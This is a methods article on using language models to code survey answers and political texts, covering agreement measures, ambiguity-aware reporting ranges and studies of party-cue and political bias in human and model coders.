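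Some respondents used the question to complain. One wrote "I think Texas public schools are declining", and the model coded this as a positive attitude to public education. In a separate run, in which the model made up its own categories, it coded a complaint about self-serving school board members as "leadership/administration", which reads as praise in a table of things that are going well.

These mistakes probably affect one side of a political argument more than the other, because people who reject a question's premise often belong to the same side. If the council asked what newcomers have brought to the town, the residents most likely to reject the premise would be those who want less immigration. A model that relied on the question's wording would count some of them as pleased with the newcomers.

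The pilot is weaker evidence of how well Claude Opus 4 can read. Langer Research gave it only the names of the categories, without definitions, and submitted everything through a web interface. Hudde and Taflinger, by contrast, sent answers to their models in batches of ten with full instructions. Some of the pilot's errors don't look like misreadings. The model coded the answer "sports" as "food and nourishment", and "access to meals" as "sports and extracurricular activities", which could easily happen if marks landed in the wrong columns of a very wide spreadsheet. The firm acknowledges that descriptions and examples might have improved the result. But a busy official might also just upload a file and ask for codes, and the pilot is a fair warning about working that way.

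### When the model writes the categories

When Claude Opus 4 devised its own codebook, it produced 21 categories, compared with the analysts' 45. It combined parents' involvement in schools with the wider community's involvement, which the analysts had kept separate, and created two overlapping categories for good teachers. Its only category that the analysts lacked was special education, which it used for three answers. Langer Research judged the coding acceptable for 42% of the first 500 answers.

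Results like these are hard to summarize in a single number because kappa and F1 require both coders to use the same list of codes. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) therefore used the adjusted Rand index, which compares how two coders group the answers, regardless of what they call the groups. For every pair of answers, it compares whether each coder put the two together or apart.

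Suppose six residents write to the council, two about doctors, one about school places and three about housing. A person makes two groups, "services" and "housing". A model makes three: "doctors", "schools" and "housing". Six answers form 15 pairs. The person puts six of these pairs together and the model four, and all four of the model's pairs are also together in the person's grouping. By chance we would expect an overlap of 6 × 4 / 15 = 1.6 pairs. The index is the overlap above chance, divided by the most it could be if we take the average of the two coders' counts as the maximum:

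ARI = (4 − 1.6) / (5 − 1.6) = 0.71

A value of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 is what random grouping would give on average.

Bergmann and colleagues applied this to 903 answers by doctoral students in Europe to six questions on topics such as their finances and well-being. GPT-5.4 and a human coder each drew up codes from the answers and then grouped the codes into broader themes. The index between person and model averaged 0.61 for the codes and 0.54 for the themes. For codes, it ranged from 0.35 on students' finances to 0.85 on a final question that invited any other comments. The two questions with the most answers had the lowest scores, so the average for codes falls to about 0.56 if each answer, rather than each question, counts equally.

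The paper describes these values as close to the consistency of human coders, for whom it gives an index of 0.68. But this figure compares a person's codes with the same person's themes. Only one person coded each question, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed on these answers. The index also drops whenever someone merges codes, even if they do so sensibly. If the model in the council example later put "doctors" and "schools" under a theme called "services", its codes and themes would also score 0.71 against each other, even though they would be consistent.

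The adjusted Rand index also doesn't measure whether the groups have similar labels, which matters for political answers. A person might label a group of answers "pressure on local services" and a model might label the same group "hostility to newcomers". The index would still be a perfect 1 if all the groups matched, although the two labels would give readers of a report very different ideas of what residents had said.

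In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), experts in the field rated the codes that six open models and several human coders had written for the same sentences. The experts generally scored the models higher on easy sentences and the human coders higher on complex ones. The human coders tended to read too much into simple statements.

### What makes an answer easy or hard to code

Short answers to concrete questions are the easiest for models to code. In *An Empirical Investigation*, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were right on 97% of codes for straightforward questions and 88% to 91% for questions that needed more interpretation. Accuracy was 7% to 11% higher for answers of fewer than 50 characters. The models had trouble with answers that gave several reasons, told a story or left the meaning implicit.

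Length is only a rough guide to how hard an answer is to code, however. "I'm not against migrants, but the town can't cope." is exactly 50 characters long, and its stance is still hard to code because the writer never states it. In Liu and colleagues' results, people and models overlapped most on codes that are clear from a message's wording, such as grading (0.63), and hardly at all on some that depend on the writer's purpose, such as a need for professional development (0.03). For a code covering lessons that offer different levels of support to different pupils, the judge endorsed 86% of the uses made only by human coders and 27% of those made only by models. In the council's codebook, "pressure on local services" resembles grading, and "mixed" is closer to the codes that require guessing the writer's purpose.

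Models also do better on familiar topics, as Mellon and colleagues suspected was the case with their own question. A national issue that newspapers discuss every day is easier for a model to code than a dispute over one hotel. Von der Heyde and colleagues think the unusual topic and the German language may both have made their task harder, but they can't separate the two effects because they tested only one topic in one language.

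Models can fail at a coding task even when people agree on it. On the answers about dating, models generally did well where people agreed. In the German survey, however, GPT-4o failed on the catch-all categories even though the two human coders had a kappa of 0.91, far higher than the American students'. Those coders were survey researchers who shared a view of how to handle "xxx". A model won't have such a convention to follow unless someone writes it into the codebook.

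## When coders disagree: model error or unclear text

If a model codes "the town can't cope" as "opposes" and the benchmark code is "mixed", most validation studies count this as a model error. But the mistake may be the model's or the benchmark coder's, or the sentence and the codebook may allow both codes. In October 2026, Nakamura and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by checking whether models and people disagree about the same texts.

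### Fourteen coding tasks from political science

The team took 13 articles from three leading political science journals and added one on climate speeches at the United Nations as a deliberately hard case. From each study they chose one yes/no concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts at random. Thirteen models, dating from May 2024 (Mistral 7B) to April 2026 (GPT-5.5), coded all 1,400 texts. The three researchers, all doctoral students at Harvard, coded the same texts. They also recruited 165 Americans online, each of whom coded 20 texts from one study.

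Most of the texts are speeches, manifestos, news reports or official documents. Only one task uses survey answers, in which people in ten countries wrote about how action on climate change might harm them. The coders decided whether each answer mentioned taxes or higher costs.

The team split the tasks into two groups of seven, according to how well the students agreed with one another:

| | Higher student agreement | Lower student agreement |
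|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and a student (all models except Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match a student when the other two students agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match a student when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Division among models when all students agree | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Division among models when students split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

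Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. On the harder tasks, agreement between models and students was slightly higher than agreement among students, though part of that difference probably comes from how the tasks were sorted. Tasks on which the students disagreed a lot by chance were more likely to be classed as harder, which lowers the students' figure more than the models'.

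The students' alpha exceeded 0.667 on three tasks: negative campaigning (0.87), taxes (0.75) and fiscal policy (0.73). Nakamura and colleagues attribute the low values on the other tasks to the students' lack of training and to rare labels, since fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes" in four of the tasks.

Rare labels can't explain why two students coding emotive rhetoric in parliament agreed on only 53% of texts, with an alpha of −0.02. A lack of training doesn't fully explain the disagreement between coders either. The team ran three further tasks with detailed codebooks that other researchers had written. In one of these, six experts had sorted sentences from British party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither. The experts' alpha with one another averaged 0.45, compared with 0.51 among the students. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had an alpha of about 0.44 with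 the experts.

### The same texts divide models and people

To see where models and students disagreed, the team checked whether two of the three students agreed on a text, then compared each model's code with the third student's. They repeated this with each student as the third. Models matched the third student far less often on texts where the other two disagreed.

Models also disagreed with one another on those texts. The team measured division as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". This is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. On texts where the students split, the models' division averaged about 0.26, equivalent to 13 models splitting 11 to 2. The models were usually unanimous or nearly so on texts where the students agreed.

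The contested texts are often easy to understand. In one UN speech, climate change is "threatening the very survival of our people", and the coder has to decide whether this presents it as an international security threat. In another text, a British minister thanks a colleague for running an effective campaign, and the coder has to decide whether ordinary parliamentary courtesy counts as emotive rhetoric. Both texts are hard to code because the codebook doesn't define where the category ends.

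Experts also disagreed more often on the texts that divided the models. Five specialists coded 20 texts each on two of the topics. They agreed with one another on 93% of the texts where the models agreed most, and on 60% of those where the models agreed least.

Still, ambiguity does not explain all of the models' disagreements with the human codes. When three students split two to one, removing one of the two who agree leaves a pair that disagrees. The 66% in the table is therefore also the rate at which models sided with the majority on split texts. Based on that rate, the average model contradicted all three students on roughly 7% of the texts they agreed about in the first group of tasks and roughly 10% in the second. Mistral 7B raises both averages somewhat. Some of these cases may be mistakes that all three students made, but many are presumably model errors.

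The online workers agreed with the students less than the models did. On the workers' samples, which deliberately included many contested texts, alpha averaged 0.20 for the workers and 0.33 for the models. The models' best result (0.66) was on the survey answers about climate costs. Their worst was on gun control, probably the most divisive of the 14 topics for Americans, where both models (−0.16) and workers (−0.15) agreed with the students less than expected by chance. These figures are imprecise because each task had only 20 texts, but they are a reason not to assume that a good result on one political topic carries over to another.

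### What a clearer codebook can fix

In one task, three students coded whether advice to US leaders during Cold War crises was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. Their alpha was only about 0.27. One of them then wrote a codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for texts that mix the two subjects. When all three coded the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64.

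They had seen the texts before, which may have helped. But several models also rose to between 0.54 and 0.64, and the models retained nothing from the first round. Online workers randomly assigned the new codebook disagreed with one another less than those assigned the old one. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

Nakamura and colleagues also tried 64 versions of each prompt on seven open models. Explicit rules for when to answer "yes" or "no" raised agreement with the students by about three percentage points, more than any other component. Telling the model to reason step by step added less than one point. A council with limited time would probably gain more from spending another afternoon on the codebook than from clever prompting.

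However, Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category can raise agreement between coders but make the coding less valid. On a divided issue, a rule such as counting every "not against, but" answer as "opposes" is also a political choice.

### Should the human code win by default?

Researchers have treated human codes as the standard because nobody can observe the true code directly, and careful human reading seemed the closest thing to it. Nakamura and colleagues argue that researchers should no longer presume the person is right when a person and a model disagree. Recent models agree with careful human coders about as well as those coders agree with one another, and both have trouble with the same texts.

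Other political scientists are also questioning human codes as the standard. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey of how the discipline uses language models, argues that human-coded standards become less secure as models match or exceed people on some tasks. This makes it more important to check whether the codes capture the concept. Bisbee and Spirling's slides from March 2025, *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, still insisted on a "gold standard" sample for checking a model's codes, but accepted one from either people or a leading model. Nakamura and colleagues cite Bisbee and Spirling's February 2026 working paper, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*, among the works that question whether human codes are free of error.

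There is good evidence that a difference between a model's code and a person's code does not, by itself, show that the model made a mistake. But it does not follow that a model with human-level agreement is as safe as a person for coding divided opinion.

Suppose 100 answers, 50 from left-wing residents and 50 from right-wing ones, are so unclear that two careful coders each put half under "mixed" and half under "opposes", with no pattern. The coders will match on about 50 answers. A model that codes every left-wing answer as "mixed" and every right-wing answer as "opposes", perhaps because the vocabulary reveals the writer's politics, will also match each coder on about 50. All three produce the same totals, and kappa is about zero for every pair. But the model's codes show a complete split between left-wing and right-wing residents that does not appear in either coder's codes.

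The model could still have a political lean, even though disagreement concentrates on unclear texts. A lean should affect those texts most, because a clear statement leaves little to infer. Nakamura and colleagues did not test for one. They report no results by the political side of the speaker or writer. They asked the online workers about age, gender, education, income and news habits, but not about party or ideology.

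Agreement among models can also hide a bias that they share. On the specialist-coded texts that the models found easiest, any two models agreed 98.6% of the time, but models matched the specialists only 89.5% of the time. The specialists matched one another 93.3% of the time, so the models' shortfall is small, and it is based on just 20 texts. Even so, the models' near-unanimity made their codes look more reliable than they were. Letting a leading model supply the gold standard, as Bisbee and Spirling allow, has the same weakness. It can show how much accuracy a cheaper model loses, but it would not detect a political lean that both models share.

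Survey answers also differ from most of the texts in the study because the council can ask respondents what they meant. Perhaps no fact settles whether a minister's thanks are emotive, but a resident who wrote "I'm not against migrants, but the town can't cope" can explain the remark. If the council asked a few hundred respondents a follow-up question, it would have a standard that depends on neither the coders nor the models.

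### The politics of the people who code

Human coders also have political views, which researchers rarely record. Casas and Williams (2022) observed in *Labeler Characteristics Bias*, the registration for their study of this problem, that researchers often check whether their coders agree and move on if agreement is satisfactory. The resulting study, *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (Webb Williams, Casas and colleagues, 2025), compared the codes that different people gave to American images and Dutch texts. Coders of different genders and political identities gave significantly different codes across a range of tasks.

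Statistically significant differences can be small, and an experiment with political statements suggests that they often are. For *Whose truth is it anyway?* (2025), Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people in the Netherlands in 2022 and another 2,000 in the United States in 2023. Each participant read party statements on four issues and coded the party as in favour, against or without a stance. Some saw clear statements, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult", and others saw vague ones, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders".

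Nearly everyone chose the expected code for the clear statements, whatever their own politics. The vague statements contained no policy position, but coders assigned them one more than 80% of the time. For these, the coder's ideological distance from the party changed the chance of a correct code by about ten percentage points in the Netherlands when only "no stance" counted as correct, and by about five points in the United States when the researchers also accepted reasonable inferences. The direction of the effect was inconsistent, and the researchers call the evidence mixed. Other measures of ideology, including whether the coder had voted for the party, showed no evidence of bias.

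This is reassuring for answers that state a position outright. For answers like the resident's, van der Velden and colleagues warn that a team of coders who all come from one end of the political spectrum could produce a biased standard. Their results don't go that far, but the reasoning is sound, because the effect of a coder's politics averages out only in a mixed team.

High agreement among coders can make a benchmark look more trustworthy without making it fairer. Suppose left-wing coders would put 60 of 100 unclear answers from right-wing residents under "opposes", and right-wing coders would put 50 there. A mixed team would disagree on some of these answers and look into why. Three left-wing coders would settle on about 60, probably with a better alpha than the mixed team. Measured against their codes, a model that put 50 under "opposes" would appear to make at least ten mistakes, while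 one that shared their lean could get a perfect score.

The risk is realistic because, as van der Velden and colleagues point out, these standards often come from a handful of people who study or work at universities. The three doctoral students in the 14-task study fit that description. Their views may well differ, but they don't report them. Their main check was to compare their codes with those of the original researchers and the specialists, who were also academics.

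Webb Williams and colleagues consider three remedies: adjusting codes for the coder's identity, weighting coders to resemble the population of interest, and analysing groups of coders separately. Weighting suits a study of how the public understands a politician's speech. It suits a consultation less well, because the council wants to know what the resident meant, not how the average voter would interpret the sentence. Separate analysis is more useful there. Comparing the results from left-wing and right-wing coders shows whether their politics change the published figures for a question and, if so, which answers to look at again.

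### Reporting a range instead of one figure

Some answers will stay unclear however good the codebook is. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the range of results that the defensible codes would allow, instead of forcing a single code on each unclear answer. They call the two ends of this range ambiguity-aware bounds.

Suppose the council asks 1,000 residents about a new reception centre, and 480 clearly favour it, 420 clearly oppose it, and 100 give ambiguous answers. Support is 48% if all the ambiguous answers mean no and 58% if they all mean yes. The council can report that range, but it can't say that a majority is in favour.

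In general, let Y be 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and let A be 1 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for a clear one. For N answers, the bounds are:

lower = (1/N) × Σ (1 − A)Y

upper = (1/N) × Σ [(1 − A)Y + A]

The same method works for comparisons between political groups, where a single figure can mislead more. Suppose the 1,000 residents are 500 supporters of party L and 500 of party R:

| | Clear yes | Clear no | Ambiguous | Range of support |
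|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party L | 200 | 280 | 20 | 40% to 44% |
| Party R | 280 | 140 | 80 | 56% to 72% |

Supporters of party R are more favourable however the unclear answers are coded, but the gap could be anywhere from 12 to 32 percentage points. Coding every unclear answer as a yes would give a gap of 28 points, and coding every one as a no would give 16, but neither figure alone would show how uncertain the gap is.

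To avoid checking thousands of answers for ambiguity by hand, the method uses disagreement among several models as a first estimate and then corrects it with a random sample that people read. Suppose the models' disagreement marks 80 of the 1,000 answers as ambiguous. The council's staff read 200 answers chosen at random and find nine ambiguous answers that were not marked and five marked answers that are in fact clear. The first estimate was therefore four too low in the sample. Each sampled answer represents five in the full set, so the corrected estimate is 80 + 5 × 4 = 100. The sample needs to be random because if staff checked only the answers on which models disagreed, they would never see an ambiguous answer that every model had coded the same way.

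A team with only one model could run it several times with some randomness and look for codes that change. How well this works depends on the model. Over ten runs, GPT-OSS 20B changed its code at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the students and 11% of those that didn't. Gemma 3 27B hardly ever changed its code on either kind.

The basic formula assumes that the codes for clear answers are correct, so a political bias in those codes would shift the whole range. A version in the study's appendix corrects such errors when the human reviewers find them. But reviewers who share the models' bias won't find them, and may also mark an answer as clear when people on the other side would dispute it. Missing an ambiguity makes the range too narrow, while marking a clear answer as ambiguous only makes it wider. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise marking an answer as ambiguous whenever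 a reasonable alternative code remains. On a divided issue, reviewers should also come from more than one side.

The team applied the method to the UN speeches and judged 24 of 200 passages ambiguous even under a revised codebook. They then estimated which kinds of countries present climate change as a security threat. Two standard methods, which give every passage a single code, produced fairly precise estimates. Allowing for ambiguity made the range of estimates much wider, and choosing different defensible codes could even reverse the direction of an estimated relationship.

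Such a range can be too wide to be useful. The students disagreed on 395 of their 1,400 texts, or 28%. If the council's coders found the same share of answers ambiguous, its estimate of support would span 28 percentage points, and the council would do better to revise the codebook or ask residents a clearer question.

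## How party names change the code given to a statement

When the wording of an answer doesn't settle its code, a coder may rely on who wrote it. If the council's resident had begun with "As a Green voter", more coders would probably have chosen "mixed". If the resident had named a far-right party instead, more would probably have chosen "opposes". Researchers call this kind of signal a party cue. They measured its effect on human coders before running the same test on language models.

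### The experiment with human coders

In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) took 200 statements on immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed all party names, then randomly gave each statement the name of the Greens, the centre-left SPÖ, the centre-right ÖVP or the far-right FPÖ, or no name at all. One coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", while another read the same sentence beginning "We Greens". Ten people each coded all 200 statements as positive towards immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear.

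The Green name made coders more likely to choose "positive", and the FPÖ name made them more likely to choose "negative". The two centrist names had no detectable effect.

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders use party names as a shortcut when a statement is ambiguous. The regression in their online appendix only weakly supports this, since the gaps between parties were not significantly larger for ambiguous statements than for clearly negative ones. Party names could still change more codes among ambiguous statements, where a slight influence is enough to change the code.

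### The same statements coded by models

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model coded every statement with each of the four party names and with no party name. The researchers repeated this ten times and kept the most frequent code.

On average, the Green name raised the share of "positive" codes by 13.9 percentage points, and the SPÖ name raised it by 6.7. The FPÖ name raised the share of "negative" codes by 17.2 points. The ÖVP name also shifted codes slightly towards "negative", except with GPT-3.5.

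The regression results allow a comparison with the human coders. Zero means that a name had no effect, and a number above zero means that it pushed codes towards "positive":

| Name added | Ten people | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06 | 2.19 |
| SPÖ (centre-left) | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| ÖVP (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| FPÖ (far-right) | −0.80 | −2.77 |

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also expresses the Green effect as a probability. For a typical statement, the name raised the chance of a "positive" code by 22 percentage points among people and by about 46 among models. The figure for models is much higher than 13.9 because, without the name, they would mostly have coded a typical statement as neutral. The 13.9 figure also averages over statements whose wording leaves little room for a name to change the code.

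The models probably rely more on party names than people do, but the difference may be smaller than it appears in the table. This kind of regression measures each effect relative to random variation in the codes. Ten people disagree for many reasons unrelated to party, but a model that gives nearly the same code every time has little random variation, so the same party effect would look larger for the model. The contrast over centrist parties is clear only for the SPÖ. For the ÖVP, the models' figure falls within the human estimate's margin of error, which is about 0.4 either way.

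When the SPÖ name appeared, GPT-4o changed 18% of its codes from neutral to positive and none from neutral to negative. People changed similar shares in both directions, which looks more like ordinary disagreement than a party effect.

GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders also depended on the party name. Alpha was 0.68 for statements with the SPÖ name and 0.37 for the same statements with the FPÖ name, although the human coders had read the names too. GPT-4o's average alpha of 0.55 does not show this gap. If the council tested GPT-4o only on answers from centre-left residents, it would overestimate how well the model codes answers from the far right. The Llama models showed no significant difference between the two party names.

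Vallejo Vera and Driggers then told the models to ignore the party. The effect remained, and the shift towards "positive" under the Green and SPÖ names grew.

The researchers also tested 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive topics. The models did not treat the parties in systematically different ways on these statements. But including any party name still affected the two OpenAI models, making GPT-3.5 choose "negative" more often and GPT-4o choose it less often.

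### How a name could influence the code

Vallejo Vera and Driggers think the effect comes from the models' training text. A model learns to represent each word partly by the words that tend to appear near it. If the training text often mentions the FPÖ alongside demands for less immigration, the model will associate the name with those demands. When a statement is vague, the name can then affect which of two codes the model chooses. The name adds little on topics where the parties have no well-known positions, which fits the result for less divisive statements. The researchers can't confirm this explanation because they can't inspect the training data.

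Other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond party names and vague sentences. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by sitting US politicians to look for partisan patterns in a model's internal activity. A single measure of that activity correctly ranked randomly chosen pairs of one Republican and one Democratic text 94.5% of the time. This suggests that a model may pick up a writer's party from wording alone.

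Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested sentences whose wording determined the right label, such as "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties". They replaced X with the names of 984 politicians and ran the sentences through 16 open models. Right-wing names generally shifted the results towards less favourable labels and left-wing names towards more favourable ones, though far-right politicians did slightly better than others on leadership. Training models to follow instructions weakened the effect without reversing it. The study measured changes in the probabilities of the labels, so its results don't show how often a name changed the label a user would receive.

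Nobody appears to have repeated the Austrian coding experiment with models released in 2026. The nearest evidence is a preregistered study summarized in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), in which models rated the strength of short political arguments and only the organization named as the source changed. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.36 out of 1 when the source was CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was the College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the two averages were almost the same (0.74 and 0.72). The effect of the source also depended on the argument for Claude Sonnet 5, while for GPT-4o it was small in every comparison. Rating an argument differs from coding a stance, but these results give no reason to assume that newer models ignore who is speaking.

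### When a party name is useful context

It is sometimes reasonable to use a party name when coding a statement. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." A left-wing party might mean better housing, and a right-wing party might mean more deportations. Loi argues more generally that ignoring the source is not a neutral default. When a reader can't check a claim directly, who made it and what they stood to lose by making it are evidence.

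A party's name should count for more when a statement's wording is more ambiguous. Suppose that 80% of the FPÖ's statements that take a side on immigration are negative and 80% of the Greens' are positive. Suppose also that the sentence about "the situation" is equally common in positive and negative statements, so its wording doesn't help a coder choose between them. If the sentence comes from the FPÖ, a coder who chooses "negative" will be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coder who guesses without the name.

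Now take a clear statement from the Austrian manifestos, which in English says that all foreigners living legally in Austria should have access to the labour market. The coders' instructions listed opening the labour market to foreign workers as an example of a positive stance. Suppose such a sentence is 50 times as common in positive statements as in negative ones. The odds that it is positive are then:

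- **From the FPÖ:** (20 / 80) × 50 = 12.5 to 1, or about 93%
- **From the Greens:** (80 / 20) × 50 = 200 to 1, or about 99.5%

"Positive" is the right code in both cases. If a coder switches to "negative" on seeing the FPÖ name, the coder is judging the party name instead of the text.

Real manifestos contain sentences that don't fit a party's reputation. In the Austrian set, one Social Democratic sentence promises to protect the country from uncontrollable immigration, and one FPÖ sentence supports the successful integration of foreigners already living there. A coder who relies heavily on party names is especially likely to miscode such sentences, which are of particular interest to researchers who study how parties change.

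Even for vague sentences, there are good reasons to leave the party name out. The Austrian instructions were to code what the statement conveyed, with "neutral or unclear" as an option, so a vague sentence counts as unclear whoever wrote it. A researcher who instead wants to code what the party probably meant should say so in the codebook.

A model's learned associations may also be out of date. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b play people with different values reacting to posts attributed to three Spanish party leaders. Its left-wing, centrist and right-wing characters ranked the leaders in the same order as matching groups in Spanish opinion polls. The match was perfect only for polls up to June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends, and weakened for right-wing respondents from 2025. A model used to code statements could have the same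 problem if a party has recently changed its position on immigration.

### Party signals in people's own answers

The case for using party names is weaker for survey answers than for manifestos, because a party writes its own manifesto, but its voters don't all share its views.

Suppose 200 residents write "Something has to be done about the situation", and half of them support a right-wing party and half a left-wing one. If asked, 70 of the right-wing residents and 30 of the left-wing ones would say they oppose immigration, and the rest would say they support it. A model that codes every right-wing answer as "opposes" and every left-wing answer as "supports" would be right about 140 people, which is better than guessing. But the published table would show a gap of 100 percentage points between the two sides, when the true gap is 40. Coding all 200 answers as "unclear" would give less information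 about each person, but it would not exaggerate the gap between the parties.

An extreme example of judging an individual by a group comes from a 2025 study by Germani and Spitale, described by Loi. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it had no source, and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese individual would be expected to share the Chinese government's position.

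People also mention parties in their answers, for different reasons. In "I've voted Labour all my life, but the town can't cope", the name shows the writer's allegiance, and a team could replace it with "[party]" before coding and lose little. In "Labour let this happen", the party is the target of the complaint, so removing its name would remove part of the opinion. Slogans are even harder to mask, because the words that reveal the writer's side may be the whole answer.

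Masking names doesn't remove every clue to a writer's politics. Yeste and colleagues masked the names of three leaders and their parties in 1,075 posts, along with campaign hashtags and user handles. They kept other politicians' names because many posts would have made little sense without them. A keyword check still found that 46% of the posts had content that made at least one of the three leaders an implausible author, for example because the writer spoke on behalf of the government. Survey answers probably reveal less, since few residents speak for a government, but complaints about "the woke council" or "Tory cuts" still suggest the respondent's politics.

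### Keeping respondent data out of the prompt

Survey files often have columns for party, past vote, age and region next to the written answers, so an official who uploads the whole file gives the model a party cue for every answer. These cues are the easiest to remove because they aren't part of what the respondent wrote. The Austrian experiments put the party name inside the sentence, so they don't show how much a separate column would affect the coding, but there is no reason to take the risk when coding doesn't require the column.

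The council could instead send the model only the question, the answer and a random identification number, and add the other columns, including answers to closed questions about politics, back after coding. If it sends answers in batches, it should shuffle them first. A file sorted by party would put many answers from one side together, and the clearer ones might influence the codes for the vague ones. Telling the model to ignore the party column is a poor substitute, because that instruction failed in Vallejo Vera and Driggers's test.

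Some answers will be harder to code without the resident's party, and more will end up as "unclear". If the council has a good reason to use party as context, it can first code every answer from the text alone, then code them all again with the party included and keep both sets of codes. This follows Loi's advice to judge a source separately from its statements. Comparing the two sets would show which residents' codes depend on their party, and staff could read those answers themselves before publishing any difference between the parties.

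## Whether a model's political leaning reaches its codes

Keeping party names and voting data out of the prompt does nothing about a political leaning that the model already has. Many studies have found that language models express left-leaning opinions, and it is tempting to conclude that the council's model will get right-wing residents wrong. But that conclusion combines three claims that need separate evidence:

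- The model expresses left-leaning opinions when someone asks for them.
- The model misreads right-leaning text more often than left-leaning text.
- The model's errors change a figure or comparison that the council publishes.

Any of these can be true without the others. A coder who wants more immigration can still see that "Send them all home" opposes it. Van der Velden and colleagues found that nearly all coders got clear statements right, whatever their own politics. A model with no detectable opinions could misread right-leaning answers if its training text contained few similar ones. Errors can also distort a published figure without favouring either side.

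### What models answer when asked for opinions

Some of the best evidence that models lean left comes from how they vote on real parliamentary motions. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They showed each model only the part of the motion that proposes an action, and compared its votes with the parties' votes. In all three countries, the models voted more like centre-left and progressive parties than like conservative and far-right ones. In the Netherlands the lean was mainly economic, and on social and cultural issues the models were close to moderate or mildly traditional parties.

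The models were small or old, and the best known were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Voting agreement is also an imperfect measure of political leaning, because a model that outputs "for" too often will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions.

Most other studies use questionnaires, often the Political Compass, an online test with 62 statements that places people on an economic scale (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). *The Hidden Bias* (2025) put every model it tested in the left-libertarian quarter. However, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) showed in *Navigating the digital spectrum* that a single run of the test is unreliable. They gave it to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages and 300 combinations of wording and format, and changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

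The larger models leaned left and libertarian on average. Gemma 3 27B answered in that direction on about 70% of statements, compared with 50% by chance. Gemma 3 1B scored near the centre, but its answers were no more consistent than chance, so its score is not evidence of moderate views.

Researchers disagree about how much such tests show. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, accepts that many of the studies use poor methods but finds their number convincing, though the number is weaker evidence if the studies share the same flaw. Hagendorff also argues that the lean is unavoidable, because developers train models to be harmless and honest, and these aims overlap more with progressive values than with conservative ones such as loyalty and respect for authority. Even if that is true of the opinions models express, it gives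 no reason to expect inaccurate codes, because an honest coder records a resident's opposition to immigration even when it disagrees.

Chalkidis (2026, *Templated or fully synthetic?*) objects that multiple-choice questions look like tests, so a model may recognize them and answer differently than it would answer a user. A common alternative is to insert topics into templates such as "Write an essay about X". Human judges found these prompts clearly less realistic than prompts from real chat logs, but ranked prompts written by Claude Opus 4.8 about as high as the real ones. Templates and model-written prompts also gave different estimates of the same model's leaning, most visibly when the imagined user was neutral. Some of the leaning that researchers attribute to models may therefore come from the wording of the test. Chalkidis did not establish whether models behave differently once they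 recognize a test.

### Why tests of chat replies don't measure coding

Developers also test their models for political bias, mostly by grading chat replies. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A GPT-5 model graded the replies for faults such as presenting political opinions as the tested model's own or covering only one side. GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions made replies more biased than charged conservative questions did.

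Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing sides, and checks whether the model helps equally with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

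The scores depend partly on the grader, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main 2025 analysis. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, replacing it with GPT-5 changed Llama 4's result most, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a reply that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Users may judge differently from either grader. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics.

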